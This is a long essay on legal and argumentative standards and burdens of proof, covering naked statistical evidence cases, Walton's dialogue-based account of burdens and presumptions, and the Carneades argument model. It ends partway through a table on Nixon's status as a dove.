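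Another explanation appeals to the likelihood ratio. Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses whichever company's bus hit Mrs. Brown, so the ratio seems to be one and the evidence worthless. Christian Dahlman argues that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above one. Even if it is one, that shows only that the market share does not change the probability, which the court might already have put at 0.8.

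Steele and Colyvan think that cases resting on naked statistics are open to challenge because the underlying statistical model is uncertain. In Blue Bus, for instance, the 80% figure might be wrong for that street at that hour. They think this is a matter of degree, and doubt that other evidence has some special quality that naked statistics lack. Their explanation fits Blue Bus well but Prisoner less well, because the story in Prisoner fixes the numbers and leaves little room for error in the model.

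Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that a verdict needs evidence with a causal connection to the fact in dispute. The evidence may be a cause of that fact, as when a debt leads to a theft, or an effect of it, as when a theft leaves fingerprints. The taxi's color explains why the witness says it was red, but the accident does not explain the company's market share. Gardiner replies that statistics can have causal connections too. Someone walking past a venue may see a crowd slipping in without paying and decide to join it. The large number of gatecrashers then helps cause that person's offense, but the number alone still seems too little to hold them liable.

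In *Just probabilities*, Lee-Stronach (2023) starts from Thomson's idea and defends the view that standards of proof reduce to probability thresholds. He combines her causal analysis with formal methods for inferring causes, and argues that working out the relevant probabilities takes more than statistics. Owning 80% of the buses would therefore not automatically give Blue Bus a 0.8 probability of liability in the sense that matters to a court. If this argument works, standards of proof can still be probability thresholds, but much of the difficulty shifts to deciding which numbers may count as the probability.

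David Enoch, Talia Fisher and Levi Spectre instead ask whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the claim had been false. A truthful witness would not have reported a blue bus if the bus had been red, whereas the market share would have been the same. In reply, Smith imagines that 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot and only one of them has paid. Police stop Joe, one of the 100. The evidence against him is sensitive if he stole on impulse, because he would otherwise have left empty-handed, but not if he is the one who paid. A court would need to know whether Joe is guilty before it could apply the test, so sensitivity cannot serve as a standard of proof.

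### Other accounts of "enough"

Allen and Pardo's own proposal, relative plausibility, replaces the threshold with a comparison of explanations. In a civil case, the side whose version of events better explains the evidence wins. A criminal conviction requires a plausible explanation on which the defendant is guilty and no plausible one on which the defendant is innocent. Mrs. Brown loses on this test because "a blue bus hit her" explains the market shares no better than "a red bus hit her" does. In Gatecrasher, the attendance figures fit equally well whether or not this spectator paid. In Prisoner, the accused could plausibly be the man who took no part. Pardo (2026) again applies the explanatory approach to statistical evidence and the preponderance standard.

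The main difficulty is that the best available explanation may still be improbable. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), who recommend probabilistic reasoning to judges, consider three explanations that exclude each other and cover every possibility, each with a probability below 0.5. They conclude that the judge can make no finding on the balance of probabilities. Suppose a house fire had an electrical cause with probability 0.4, an arsonist with 0.35 and a cigarette with 0.25. If the court accepts the electrical explanation because it is better than each of the others, it accepts an explanation that is 60% likely to be false. Defenders of choosing the best explanation can let the other side combine its explanations into "something other than the wiring", but the court is then doing almost the same thing as deciding whether the wiring is more than 50% likely to be the cause.

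Dale Nance adds the requirement that the evidence as a whole be reasonably complete, meaning that it includes everything one would expect from a conscientious investigation. A claim can be probable on the evidence presented and still fail because that evidence is too thin. The requirement helps with Blue Bus, where Mrs. Brown should not win on market share if her lawyers never asked for the companies' timetables or checked the buses for damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that it helps with the other two cases, in which the missing evidence does not exist and nobody is at fault for that. This is clearly right about Prisoner, but in Gatecrasher one could reply that the evidence is missing because the organizers chose not to issue tickets.

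Probabilists can accept Nance's point. David Kaye, for example, argues that fact-finders should lower their probability when the evidence is suspiciously thin. But adjusting the probability for how complete the evidence is hides a useful distinction. A claim could have a probability of 0.6 after a thorough investigation or after a quick look, and these cases call for different responses because only in the second might more investigation help.

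In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Gardiner argues that whether evidence meets a standard of proof depends on which possible errors it rules out. The idea comes from a theory of knowledge on which people know something if their evidence rules out every relevant way of being wrong. For example, someone can know that there is milk in the fridge without ruling out that a burglar drank it overnight. Gardiner models the preponderance, clear-and-convincing and reasonable-doubt standards this way, without numerical thresholds. A stricter standard can require evidence against more remote errors.

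On this account, the statistics in the three cases fail for much the same reason. The market shares do not exclude a red bus, the attendance figures do not exclude that this spectator paid, and the headcount in the yard does not exclude that this prisoner took no part. Testimony from a witness who saw a blue bus does exclude a red one, unless there is reason to suspect a lie or a mistake. However, the account depends on which errors are relevant, and these need not be the probable ones. If probability determined relevance, the account would again rely on a numerical threshold. If something else determines it, two jurors could disagree about relevance as easily as about where to set a threshold.

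Smith's proposal relies on what he calls normic support. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would take more explanation for the claim to be false than for it to be true. If a witness says that the bus was blue and it was not, there must be some explanation, such as a hallucination, a lie, or a red-company bus with a blue logo. If the evidence is that 90% of the buses are blue, as in his version of the case, and this one was not, no explanation is needed beyond its being one of the other 10%. The same goes for a spectator who turns out to have paid and a prisoner who turns out to be the innocent one, so on this proposal none of the three defendants should lose.

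Normic support is defeasible. If the witness admits under cross-examination to being prone to color hallucinations, an error would no longer be surprising, and the support disappears. Smith also proposes normic support only as a necessary condition, which courts can apply together with a probability threshold. Courts would need both, because normic support can coexist with a low probability. Suppose ten independent things could have misled a witness, each with a probability of one in ten. Any of them would explain an error, but the chance that none occurred is only about 0.35.

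DNA evidence is a harder case for Smith's test. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect only by searching a database for a profile that matches a sample from the crime scene. An innocent person could match by chance, and the match would need no further explanation, so Smith's test would rule out a conviction based on the match alone. Some American courts have allowed such convictions. A Missouri appeals court accepted DNA evidence as sufficient where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and the sample was hard to explain by casual contact. Smith leaves open whether this counts against the convictions or against his test, but at odds like those it seems to count against the test.

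Smith's definition of normic support raises another problem. Gardiner points out that, because Smith defines it in terms of normal circumstances, an irrelevant fact can support a claim that is normally true anyway. For example, facts about polar bears' paws would support the claim that grass is green. Silva (2025), in *Legal Standards of Proof*, discusses a different problem, which is that merely statistical evidence can sometimes give normic support. If so, the test does not exclude all such evidence, and a court would have to examine each kind separately.

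*Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* argues that if an account looks for a quality of evidence other than probability, that quality must be valuable, suit the role of standards of proof in managing legal risk, and be feasible to use. The paper finds that Gardiner's relevant-alternatives account, and two others that redefine risk, each fail at least one of these requirements.

Some philosophers hold that a verdict requires knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery can be almost certain that it has lost, but most people hesitate to say that the ticket holder knows this before hearing the result. Gatecrasher and Prisoner look very similar to the lottery case, and Blue Bus looks fairly similar. However, nobody can know something false, so a court that convicts an innocent person on excellent but misleading evidence would fail to meet this standard, even if it reasoned perfectly.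 Gardiner thinks any good account must allow such evidence to satisfy the burden of proof.

Sarah Moss avoids part of this difficulty by allowing knowledge of probabilities. On her account, a civil plaintiff wins if the fact-finder is more than 50% confident that the defendant is liable and this confidence amounts to knowledge. A person can know that a claim is probable even if the claim turns out to be false. For a criminal conviction, the fact-finder must know at least that guilt is extremely likely. But it is not obvious why the jurors in Prisoner do not know this. Smith, who would not convict Joe, grants that one could perhaps justifiably believe that Joe is very likely a thief. Moss must explain why the same belief falls short of knowledge.

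Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, requires rational belief instead of knowledge, so a false verdict can still be a proper one. He adopts Hannes Leitgeb's account of belief, on which, roughly, it is rational to believe a claim if its probability would stay high after we learned anything compatible with it. Suppose the jurors in Prisoner learn that the innocent man is either the accused or one particular other prisoner. This is compatible with guilt, but it cuts the probability of guilt from 0.99 to 0.5. The original probability was therefore not stable, so the jurors should not believe the accused is guilty. The same reasoning applies to a spectator at the rodeo.

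Blue Bus shows that this approach has a weakness, because the verdict can depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If the only possibilities are "a blue bus" and "a red bus", no new information compatible with a blue bus lowers its probability below 0.8, and belief seems rational. If the court lists every bus separately, it might learn that the culprit was one of two particular buses, one from each company, and the probability of a blue bus would then fall to 0.5.

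### What these accounts would require of an argument

All these accounts can apply outside court. Suppose a survey finds that 95% of the houses on a street are empty on weekday mornings, and someone concludes that nobody is home at number 12, where the drive is empty but a radio is playing. The survey alone makes this conclusion highly probable. Relative plausibility would also require the conclusion to explain the radio and the empty drive better than "someone is in the kitchen" does. Under Nance's requirement, the person should have rung the bell first. Gardiner's test would require evidence against any serious possibility of error, such as someone being home while the car is at the mechanic's. The critical questions that Godden and Walton discuss could help identify such possibilities.

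To have normic support, the argument would need evidence that would be strange if someone were home, such as a neighbor's report that the whole family left with suitcases. To pass Günther's test, the conclusion would have to remain probable as compatible details come in. On the knowledge accounts, the evidence would have to be good enough for someone to know that nobody is home, or at least to know that it is likely.

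The courier with a parcel can rely on the survey alone, but in Blue Bus, Gatecrasher and Prisoner, a verdict makes a particular defendant pay or go to prison. Perhaps we need more than a high probability only when a conclusion will count against someone. Smith would probably disagree, because he is inclined to think that the odds alone do not justify believing that a lottery ticket has lost, even though that belief wrongs nobody.

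## Who has to prove what: Walton's account of the burden of proof

Two people can agree on what counts as enough support for a claim and still disagree about who has to supply it. A landlord says a tenant burned the carpet, and the tenant says the burn was there when he moved in. If nobody took photographs, each can point out that the other has proved nothing. Douglas Walton approached such disputes by treating the burden of proof as existing only between the two sides of a conversation.

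In *Burden of Proof* (1988), Walton defined the burden of proof as an allocation in a reasoned dialogue that sets how strong an argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. A reasoned dialogue is an idealized exchange in which two sides take turns. Each side has commitments, the statements it has accepted and must stand by. Rules determine which moves add or remove commitments, and the dialogue succeeds when it reaches its goal.

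The definition covers both who must prove something and how much proof is enough. A later formal version, which Godden and Wells (2022) explain in *Burdens of Proposing*, makes this plainer by representing a burden as a set of three things: the arguers who have it, the proposition they must prove, and the standard of proof that applies. In a criminal trial, these are the prosecution, the defendant's guilt, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Changing any of the three changes the burden. For example, the end of the "true doubt" rule for benefits claims changed only who had it.

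Walton saw the burden of proof as the only way to keep arguments about controversial questions from going on forever. Once the two sides have set the burden, they can tell after a limited number of moves whether anyone has met it.

Walton also listed what determines the initial burden of proof: what each side sets out to prove, the rules of the dialogue, how plausible each side's thesis is initially, and special concerns such as safety. For instance, a doctor in an emergency should presume that the patient is in danger if the situation is unclear and the drawbacks of acting on that presumption are not too great.

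The role of initial plausibility is less clear. Walton describes a Canadian television program, *The Great Debate*, in which the audience voted before and after hearing two speakers, and the speaker who gained support won. If 80 of 100 people favored one side beforehand and 70 did afterward, the other side won with 30 votes. This rule is fair to debaters because it does not penalize them for defending an unpopular view, but it would be a poor way to decide what to accept, since a claim can gain a lot of support and still have too little.

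### Five burdens in one dispute

Walton and the computer scientist Thomas Gordon later distinguished five burdens, which are the burdens of claiming, questioning, production and persuasion, and the tactical burden. One of Walton's examples, with some details added, can illustrate all five. A customer says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's and never got it back. She has lost the receipt and sues for the price of the dress.

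The burden of claiming applies at the opening. The customer must state facts that, if true, would entitle her to compensation, such as that she handed over the dress and the cleaner did not return it. If she says only that she is unhappy with the service, she has no case, even if that is true.

The cleaner then has the burden of questioning, which means he must dispute whatever he does not want to concede. If he denies receiving the dress but does not dispute her claim that its price was $200, the price is settled and she does not have to prove it.

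She does have to produce some evidence that she delivered the dress, and she meets this burden of production by testifying that she handed it over on a Monday morning.

If the case ended now, the judge would have her testimony and nothing on the other side, so she would probably win. The cleaner therefore has the tactical burden. No rule requires him to respond, but he is likely to lose if he doesn't. He produces his books, which contain no record of the dress. If the judge finds the books at least as convincing as her testimony, the tactical burden shifts to her. She might then call a friend who saw her go into the shop with the dress and come out without it, which would shift the burden back to the cleaner.

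The burden of persuasion matters at the end of the case. If the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced, the customer loses because she has had that burden on the question of delivery from the beginning. Walton's version does not include the friend, and the judge rules for the cleaner.

Only the tactical burden moves back and forth. The law assigns the burdens of production and persuasion, whereas each party works out its own tactical burden by estimating its risk of losing. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, takes this distinction from the legal theorists Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor. But he describes the burden of production as shifting too, because he groups it with the tactical burden as a "local" burden, which concerns a particular argument and not the whole dispute. It is clearer to keep the production and tactical burdens separate. When the customer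 testified, she met her burden of production, but the cleaner did not acquire one, since he could have stayed silent and hoped that the judge would disbelieve her.

Some apparent shifts in the burden of proof are separate burdens on separate issues. In an injury suit, for example, the defendant may argue that the plaintiff's own carelessness contributed to the injury. Walton reported in 1988 that some American states required plaintiffs to prove that they had not been careless, while England and other states required defendants to prove that the plaintiffs had been. Under either rule, the burden stays where the law assigned it, but the choice of rule decides the issue when no one can tell whether the plaintiff was careless.

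### Whether a question shifts the burden

The tactical burden moves when someone adds a good argument. It is harder to say whether it also moves when someone only asks a question, partly because questions can contain claims. Walton gives the example of a member of parliament who asks why the government has made his constituents the targets of "savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government's spokesman replies that it is doing its best to retrain workers and proceed humanely. The spokesman could have asked the questioner to justify this description of the cuts, but the reply leaves it unchallenged. The nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately compared this kind of mistake to troops who leave a fort they could have held and lose in the open field.

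The same difficulty arises with critical questions. In an appeal to expert opinion, someone argues that a claim is true because an expert in the relevant subject asserts it. Godden and Walton list six critical questions for this scheme. Suppose an engineer says that a footbridge is safe. The questions are then:

- How credible is she as an expert?
- Is she an expert in the field that the claim belongs to?
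- What did she say that implies the claim?
- Is she personally trustworthy?
- Does the claim agree with what other experts say?
- Does her opinion rest on evidence?

The questions about her field and about what she said test whether the premises are acceptable. The other four test sufficiency, since relying on a bridge engineer could be unwise even if she did call the bridge safe.

Walton's earlier view, from 1996, was that asking an appropriate critical question is enough to shift the burden, so that the argument fails until its proponent answers. This works well for the question about evidence, because anyone who relies on the engineer assumes she had some basis for her opinion and can reasonably be expected to find out what it was. But it works badly for the question about trustworthiness, because anyone could then suspend any expert's testimony just by asking "But is she honest?", without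 any reason for suspicion.

In 2003 and 2004, Walton, Chris Reed and Henry Prakken proposed treating the questions differently. Some of them challenge an assumption that the argument already makes, and these shift the burden without any evidence behind them. Others amount to an accusation, and the questioner needs evidence for it. (The computer model Carneades builds this difference into its types of premise.)

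The philosopher Robert Pinto went further, arguing that critical questions only suggest where a critic might look for evidence against an argument, and that asking them has no force in itself. He pointed out that a proponent can often give a perfunctory answer. Suppose someone argues that she must drive to a meeting because there is no other way to get there. A colleague asks whether there really is no alternative, and she replies, "None that I can think of. Can you?" The colleague then has to name an alternative, such as a train.

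Godden and Walton accept that this describes one use of the questions. On their account, the burden depends on how someone asks. A colleague who just wants to know whether she has considered the alternatives needs no evidence, and the question may make her realize that she hasn't. But a colleague who uses the question to claim that there is a better way must support that claim.

Their account also limits how long a critic can keep asking questions. Once the proponent has answered, the critic has to show what is wrong with the answer, and if he can't, the questioning on that point is over. This deals with someone who replies "why?" to everything. It still leaves plenty of room for disagreement in ordinary cases, because the same words can be a request for information or an accusation. "Did she inspect the bridge herself?" could be either, so two people judging the exchange might disagree about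 who had the burden even if they agreed about everything the engineer did.

### Persuasion, inquiry and deliberation

Walton thought that burdens of proof also depend on the kind of dialogue people are having. He distinguished seven kinds, including negotiation and quarreling, but the debate about burdens mostly concerns persuasion, inquiry and deliberation.

A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion. If one sister says their father's will is a forgery and the other says it is genuine, each must prove her thesis. If the second sister only doubts that it is a forgery, only the first has a burden of proof.

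An inquiry starts from a need for proof. The participants choose a proposition at the outset and collect evidence together to prove or disprove it. Walton, Alice Toniolo and Timothy Norman, whose work Godden and Wells discuss, say the standard of proof is typically high. The kind of dialogue also affects which arguments are legitimate. People deciding whether to close a bridge should consider the cost, but investigators finding out why a bridge fell should not reject an explanation because it would be expensive for somebody if true.

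Deliberation starts from a practical choice, such as where a group should go for dinner. At that point nobody has a thesis to prove. In 2010 Walton suggested that a burden of proof arises only when someone defends a particular option and the deliberation temporarily becomes a persuasion dialogue. Walton, Toniolo and Norman later argued that deliberation has no burden of proof of the kind found in persuasion, only a burden of explanation. Under their rules, someone who suggests an option and cannot defend it does not have to withdraw it. The group moves on and may still adopt the option later if the alternatives fall through or new information supports it.

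Godden and Wells agree that people often begin deliberating without a thesis, but they hold that even suggestions carry some burden. They distinguish recommending an option from merely proposing it for consideration. Someone who recommends the Thai restaurant must be ready to show that the group *should* go there, while someone who proposes it need only be ready to show that the group *could*. They divide this possibility into four kinds, which they call worldly, deontic, instrumental and practical. For a restaurant, these might cover whether it is still in business, whether the group is allowed in, whether it would serve their purpose, and whether they can get there before it closes.

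They also reply to the argument from new information. In a persuasion dialogue too, a claim that someone has failed to defend may later turn out to be right, yet people expect its proponent to withdraw it until it does. They don't think it matters that deliberation begins without a thesis, because someone who says "We should go to the Thai restaurant" takes on the same burden whether he says it before the discussion or halfway through.

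Godden and Wells seem right about proposals that people have good reason to think impossible. A restaurant that closed last year should come off the list. But if nobody knows whether a restaurant has a free table, it makes more sense to keep it on the list and call, as Walton, Toniolo and Norman's rule would allow. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Walton himself wrote in 2019 of a "burden of defending or justifying a proposal".

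He compared the standard for the group's final choice to the preponderance of the evidence, since the best proposal wins even if it is only slightly better than the rest. The comparison is loose when there are more than two options, because the best of three restaurants may still have less than an even chance of pleasing everyone.

### Whether presumptions really shift a burden

Sometimes people who reject a claim must argue against it before anyone has argued for it. In law, for example, a court may presume that someone is dead if they have disappeared and nobody has heard from them for more than seven years. Whoever relies on the presumption has to prove the absence, and anyone who disagrees has to produce some evidence that the person is alive. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, define a presumption as a status that a claim has when the burden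 of proof rests with whoever would reject it.

In Walton's later work, presumptions typically rest on both evidence and practical reasons. If no one has heard from a person for seven years, that is some evidence of death, though perhaps not enough on its own to meet the standard of proof. But the person's estate has to be settled eventually, which is a practical reason to accept the conclusion provisionally. Together, the evidence and the practical reason are supposed to shift the burden and let the dialogue continue.

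Bodlović (2017), in *Dialogical Features of Presumptions*, argues that this combination does not work by Walton's own rules. If the two sides are trying to settle whether the missing man is dead, only evidence is relevant, and the family's need to divide the estate is not evidence, so the argument is too weak to shift the burden. If they are instead deciding what to do about the estate, the practical reasons are relevant, but the presumption is then an ordinary proposal backed by reasons, and opponents have to answer it only as they would any other good argument. A presumption has no special power to shift the burden in either case.

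Bodlović also doubts that everything Walton calls a presumption belongs in one category. In one of Walton's examples, a pilot tells passengers after some turbulence that they may unfasten their seat belts. A few minutes later, with no evidence of more turbulence, he tells them to fasten the belts again, just in case. Walton says the pilot presumed there might be turbulence. But presumptions are supposed to give way to contrary evidence, and Bodlović points out that the pilot already had all the available evidence, none of which suggested turbulence. It is hard to see what could have overturned his presumption.

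The main objection has a reply in the case of the missing man. The practical reasons can justify the general rule about seven years' absence, which the law adopts in advance, so a judge who applies the rule does not have to treat the family's needs as evidence that this particular man is dead. But this reply works only if someone has the authority to adopt such a rule. The logician Alfred Sidgwick, whom Godden and Walton discuss, argued in 1884 that nobody has that authority outside special institutions. He thought that if someone in an everyday argument ignores a supposed burden, the only consequence is that the claim remains untested and the audience unconvinced. Bodlović's objection is therefore much stronger for everyday presumptions than for legal ones.

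### How common uneven burdens are

Philosophers often claim that their opponents have the burden of proof. William Lycan, for example, has argued that anyone who says something is impossible must argue for it, unless it is obviously impossible. He applied this to free will and held that the burden is on those who say free will cannot exist if earlier events determine everything we do.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the burden of proof in its place*, are suspicious of such claims. They argue that everyone in a reasoned discussion generally has to give reasons for what they say, and that one-sided burdens are exceptions. The standard examples of one-sided burdens come from law and formal debate, which in their view do not aim at truth. They think uneven burdens are unjustified in discussions that do aim at truth, except in special cases.

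Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, reply that "burden of proof" covers two requirements. An attitudinal burden requires someone to *have* good enough evidence for their position, while a dialectical burden requires them to *present* evidence for it in a discussion. The difference is like that between needing a visa to be in a country and having to show it to someone.

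They agree with Dare and Kingsbury about the attitudinal burden. When people only want to know whether a claim is true, evidence that makes it more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. Someone who wants a probability of 0.9 before believing the claim has no reason to accept a lower probability before believing the denial.

The attitudinal burden can be uneven when people have to act. Suppose a man is wondering whether to climb his brother's ladder to clean the gutters, and a fall would be nine times as bad as leaving them dirty. By the same calculation that gave a threshold for criminal verdicts, he should climb only if the ladder is more than 90% likely to be safe. He doesn't need evidence that the ladder is unsafe to justify staying on the ground. By contrast, a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road loses as much by wrongly going left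 as by wrongly going right, so the burden is even.

Walton discusses an example that shows how much can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Contaminated heparin, an imported blood thinner, had killed patients in the United States. At the time, the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that an imported drug ingredient was unsafe. A member of an energy and commerce committee suggested that the importer should instead have to show that it was safe. If nobody had any evidence about a shipment, it would enter the country under the existing rule but not under the proposed one.

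The precautionary principle in environmental policy applies the same idea more widely. Roughly, if an action might cause severe or irreversible harm and there is no conclusive evidence that it won't, the burden of proof falls on those who want to take it. Critics reply that excessive caution also does harm, citing, for example, a cholera outbreak that resulted from fear of chlorinated water. Their warning is fair, because the principle accounts for the harm of wrongly allowing an action but not the harm of wrongly preventing one.

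Aijaz and colleagues disagree with Dare and Kingsbury about the dialectical burden. They think it is often uneven even when people care only about truth, because people have limited time and making everyone defend everything would waste it. If a stranger says his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should say why, but if he says the Crimean War was faked, he should give his reasons first. Tax authorities ask taxpayers for evidence of their income because taxpayers have the records. At the fork in the road, once the driver has found good evidence that the appointment is to the left, a passenger who prefers to go right should explain why, although each of them still needs the same evidence as before.

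Aijaz and colleagues present this as a way to reconcile the two positions, assuming that Dare and Kingsbury almost certainly meant attitudinal burdens. That assumption may be too generous, because Dare and Kingsbury define having the burden as being rationally required "to argue for or provide evidence for your position", which sounds more like the dialectical kind. If so, the two sides really disagree about how many exceptions there are, and Aijaz and colleagues have the stronger case, since it would be absurd to make Chris prove his name at every party.

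Even so, their distinction limits what anyone gains by placing the burden on an opponent. If Lycan is right about the dialectical burden, people who think free will is possible may wait for an argument against it. But they still need their own evidence to believe that it is possible. A moral presumption, such as one against lying, raises the same question of whether it settles what to believe or only who should argue first.

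### Arguments from ignorance

The argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. Textbooks traditionally call it a fallacy, and it often is one. Walton described it as a step from not accepting a claim to accepting its denial, and he thought the burden of proof often determines whether the step is legitimate.

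In the case of the lost dress, the customer could not prove that the cleaner had received the dress, so the judge treated him as not having received it. If she had argued instead that he must have received it because he could not prove that he hadn't, her argument would have had the same form as the judge's. Walton considers the judge's argument reasonable and the customer's fallacious because the burden of proof was on the customer. An acquittal is reasonable on the same grounds when the prosecution has failed to prove guilt.

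Walton conceded that ending any dispute by pointing to an unmet burden of proof could count as an argument from ignorance. He did not think all such arguments were fallacious, because their conclusions are only plausible and people can hold them tentatively.

Some of Walton's other examples depend less clearly on a burden of proof. In one, the FBI investigates thoroughly whether Bob is a Soviet spy and finds nothing, and the investigating commission concludes that he is not a spy. Walton notes that a careful search might count as positive evidence, in which case the commission is not arguing from ignorance. The strength of its argument depends on how likely the search was to find something, and we can calculate this without assigning a burden of proof. Suppose there are 1,000 people like Bob, of whom 100 are spies, and an investigation catches 90% of spies and never accuses anyone innocent.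 It would miss 10 spies and clear 900 innocent people, so someone it cleared would have only about a 1% chance of being a spy. If it caught just 10% of spies, it would miss 90, and the chance would be about 9%, hardly lower than the 10% chance before the investigation.

This is a reason to take seriously the doubts of Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whom Aijaz and colleagues cite. Hahn and Oaksford argue that the burden of proof is not enough to explain what is wrong with fallacious arguments from ignorance. For example, if the cleaner writes down every item he receives, the missing entry in his books is real evidence that he never had the dress. If he often forgets, the missing entry is very weak evidence, and his case depends much more on the customer having the burden of proof.

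In another of Walton's examples, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should treat it as loaded until he has checked, because treating a loaded gun as empty could kill someone. The risk justifies handling the gun this way, but it doesn't justify believing that the gun is loaded. If the police asked Larry whether it was loaded, the honest answer would be that he didn't know. Aijaz and colleagues make the same point about the ladder, which the man should not climb even though he may have no opinion about whether it is safe.

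Walton sometimes suggested that presumptions and arguments from ignorance are almost the same thing. Bodlović (2019) explores the limits of this view in *Presumptions, and How They Relate to Arguments from Ignorance*. The presumption of innocence shows one difference. It applies from the start of a trial, before the prosecution could prove anything, whereas the argument that a defendant should go free because the prosecution failed to prove guilt can only be made at the end.

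## Carneades: computing whether a claim meets its standard

Walton's account leaves people to keep track of the burdens themselves, which is hard in a long dispute because one new argument can change who would win several issues at once. In *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) turned this task into a computation. They named the model after an ancient Greek skeptic who stressed plausible reasoning, and implemented it as a program.

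The program calculates whether each statement in a dispute is acceptable, meaning that the arguments so far meet the statement's standard of proof. People or other software have to read the texts, judge how strong each argument is and decide who may speak next. If someone adds an argument or questions a statement, the program runs again, and the answers may change.

Most earlier models in artificial intelligence worked from a fixed set of sentences. A conclusion followed if an argument for it survived every counterargument one could build from the same set. Gordon and colleagues thought this left out too much. Suppose a plaintiff argues that he has a contract because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. The logic is fine, but under Dutch civil law he must still support the offer and the acceptance with evidence, such as testimony. If he does and the defendant still says nothing,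 his argument succeeds, because a Dutch court must accept factual claims that the other party does not question. A set of sentences doesn't show who has questioned what, so the model needs that information separately.

### The inputs

The largest input is the argument graph, a network of statements and arguments. Each argument has a conclusion, a set of premises and a direction, pro or con. The conclusion of one argument can be a premise of another. Premises that support a conclusion only together belong in one argument, which fails if any of them fails. Independent reasons are entered as separate arguments, any one of which may be enough. A statement and its denial share one place in the graph, so an argument for "the cleaner received the dress" is also an argument against "the cleaner did not receive the dress".

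Each statement also has a status, which records what people have done with it so far. A statement is *stated* once someone uses it in an argument, and *questioned* once someone makes it an issue. The parties or a judge may later decide that it is *accepted* or *rejected*, and accepting it automatically rejects its denial.

In Carneades, people decide whether to accept a statement, and the program calculates whether it is acceptable. The program relies on people's decisions even when the arguments do not support them, but anyone can compare a decision with the calculation to see whether the decision was justified.

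The remaining inputs are a standard of proof for each statement and a ranking of the arguments by strength. The ranking can be incomplete, leaving some pairs of arguments with neither ranked above the other. The model does not determine the ranking. Gordon (2007), in *Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs*, imagines jurors deliberating about how to rank the evidence while software shows them what each ranking would imply. For example, the software can show whether the verdict depends on which of two witnesses the jurors find more convincing.

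### Three types of premise

Suppose the customer who lost her dress argues that the cleaner owes her $200. Her argument might have one of each of the three kinds of premise that Gordon and colleagues distinguish. The ordinary premise is that the cleaner received the dress, which she has to support even if the cleaner doesn't dispute it. The assumption is that the dress was worth $200, which the judge can take for granted until the cleaner disputes it. The exception is that she signed a waiver, which the cleaner has to show.

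An argument succeeds only if all its premises hold, and the table shows when they do. Somewhat awkwardly, an exception "holds" when it does not defeat the argument. In this example, the exception holds as long as nobody has established that there was a waiver.

| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise holds | Assumption holds | Exception holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | if the statement is acceptable | yes | if the statement is not acceptable |
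| Questioned | if the statement is acceptable | if the statement is acceptable | if the statement is not acceptable |
| Accepted | yes | yes | no |
| Rejected | no | no | yes |

Before the cleaner responds, the customer needs to support the premise about the delivery but not the one about the price. If he questions the price, that premise stops holding until she supports it. Questioning whether she signed a waiver has no effect unless he gives an acceptable argument that she did. The type of each premise therefore determines which side has the burden of production for it.

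The exception "unless she signed a waiver" and the assumption "she signed no waiver" both let the argument succeed while nobody mentions waivers, but they differ once the cleaner merely asks about one. The assumption then fails until the customer gives evidence that she never signed one, whereas the exception still lets the argument succeed.

### How the program reaches an answer

The calculation has four steps:

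1. A statement is acceptable if the arguments about it satisfy its standard of proof.
2. Whether they satisfy the standard depends on which of the pro and con arguments are applicable.
3. An argument is applicable if all its premises hold. (The 2007 paper calls such an argument "defensible".)
4. Whether a premise holds depends on its type, on the status of its statement and, in many cases, on whether that statement is acceptable, which takes the program back to step 1.

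This process ends because every chain of arguments starts with statements that no argument supports. Those statements are not acceptable under any of the paper's three standards, and the program can work upward from them.

Suppose nobody has given evidence yet in the customer's case. No argument supports the delivery, so it is not acceptable. Her ordinary premise therefore fails, so her argument is not applicable and the claim for $200 is not acceptable either. When she testifies that she handed over the dress, an applicable argument supports the delivery and none opposes it, so the claim for $200 becomes acceptable. When the cleaner produces his books, they count as an argument against the delivery. Whether the delivery remains acceptable then depends on its standard of proof.

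The process would fail if a statement could depend on itself. Suppose Ana and Ben each say that the other is a liar, and each one's word counts against the other unless the speaker is a liar. The program would have to determine whether Ana is a liar before it could determine whether Ben is, and vice versa. There are also two consistent answers, since either of them could be the only liar.

Gordon and colleagues therefore do not allow cycles in the graph. They don't consider this a severe restriction. Two arguments with opposite conclusions don't create a cycle, because they count as a pro and a con argument about the same statement. Many other systems also forbid using a statement to support itself. They leave cycles that run through exceptions, like Ana and Ben's, to future work. This gap is narrow, but it affects real cases, because witnesses do accuse each other of lying.

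Gordon and colleagues prove that, for graphs without cycles, the calculation gives exactly one answer for every statement and every premise. Like the calculation, the proof starts with the statements at the bottom of the graph, which have a definite answer, and works upward, because each higher statement gets a definite answer from those below it.

### The three standards

The paper defines three standards of proof, from the weakest to the strictest:

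- A statement meets the *scintilla of evidence* standard if it has at least one applicable pro argument.
- It meets the *best argument* standard if it has an applicable pro argument with priority over every applicable con argument.
- It meets the *dialectical validity* standard if it has at least one applicable pro argument and no applicable con argument.

Any statement that meets one of these standards also meets the weaker ones.

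Gordon illustrates the best argument standard with a puzzle from artificial intelligence about whether Richard Nixon was a dove. Nixon was a Quaker, and Quakers are generally doves, but he was also a Republican, and Republicans are generally hawks. In Gordon's version, nobody has supported the generalization about Republicans. Since it is an ordinary premise, the con argument is not applicable, and "Nixon was a dove" is acceptable. If someone supports the generalization, the answer depends on the standard and the ranking, as the following table shows.

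| Arguments about "Nixon was a dove" | Scintilla of evidence | Best argument | Dialectical validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Quaker argument is applicable | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
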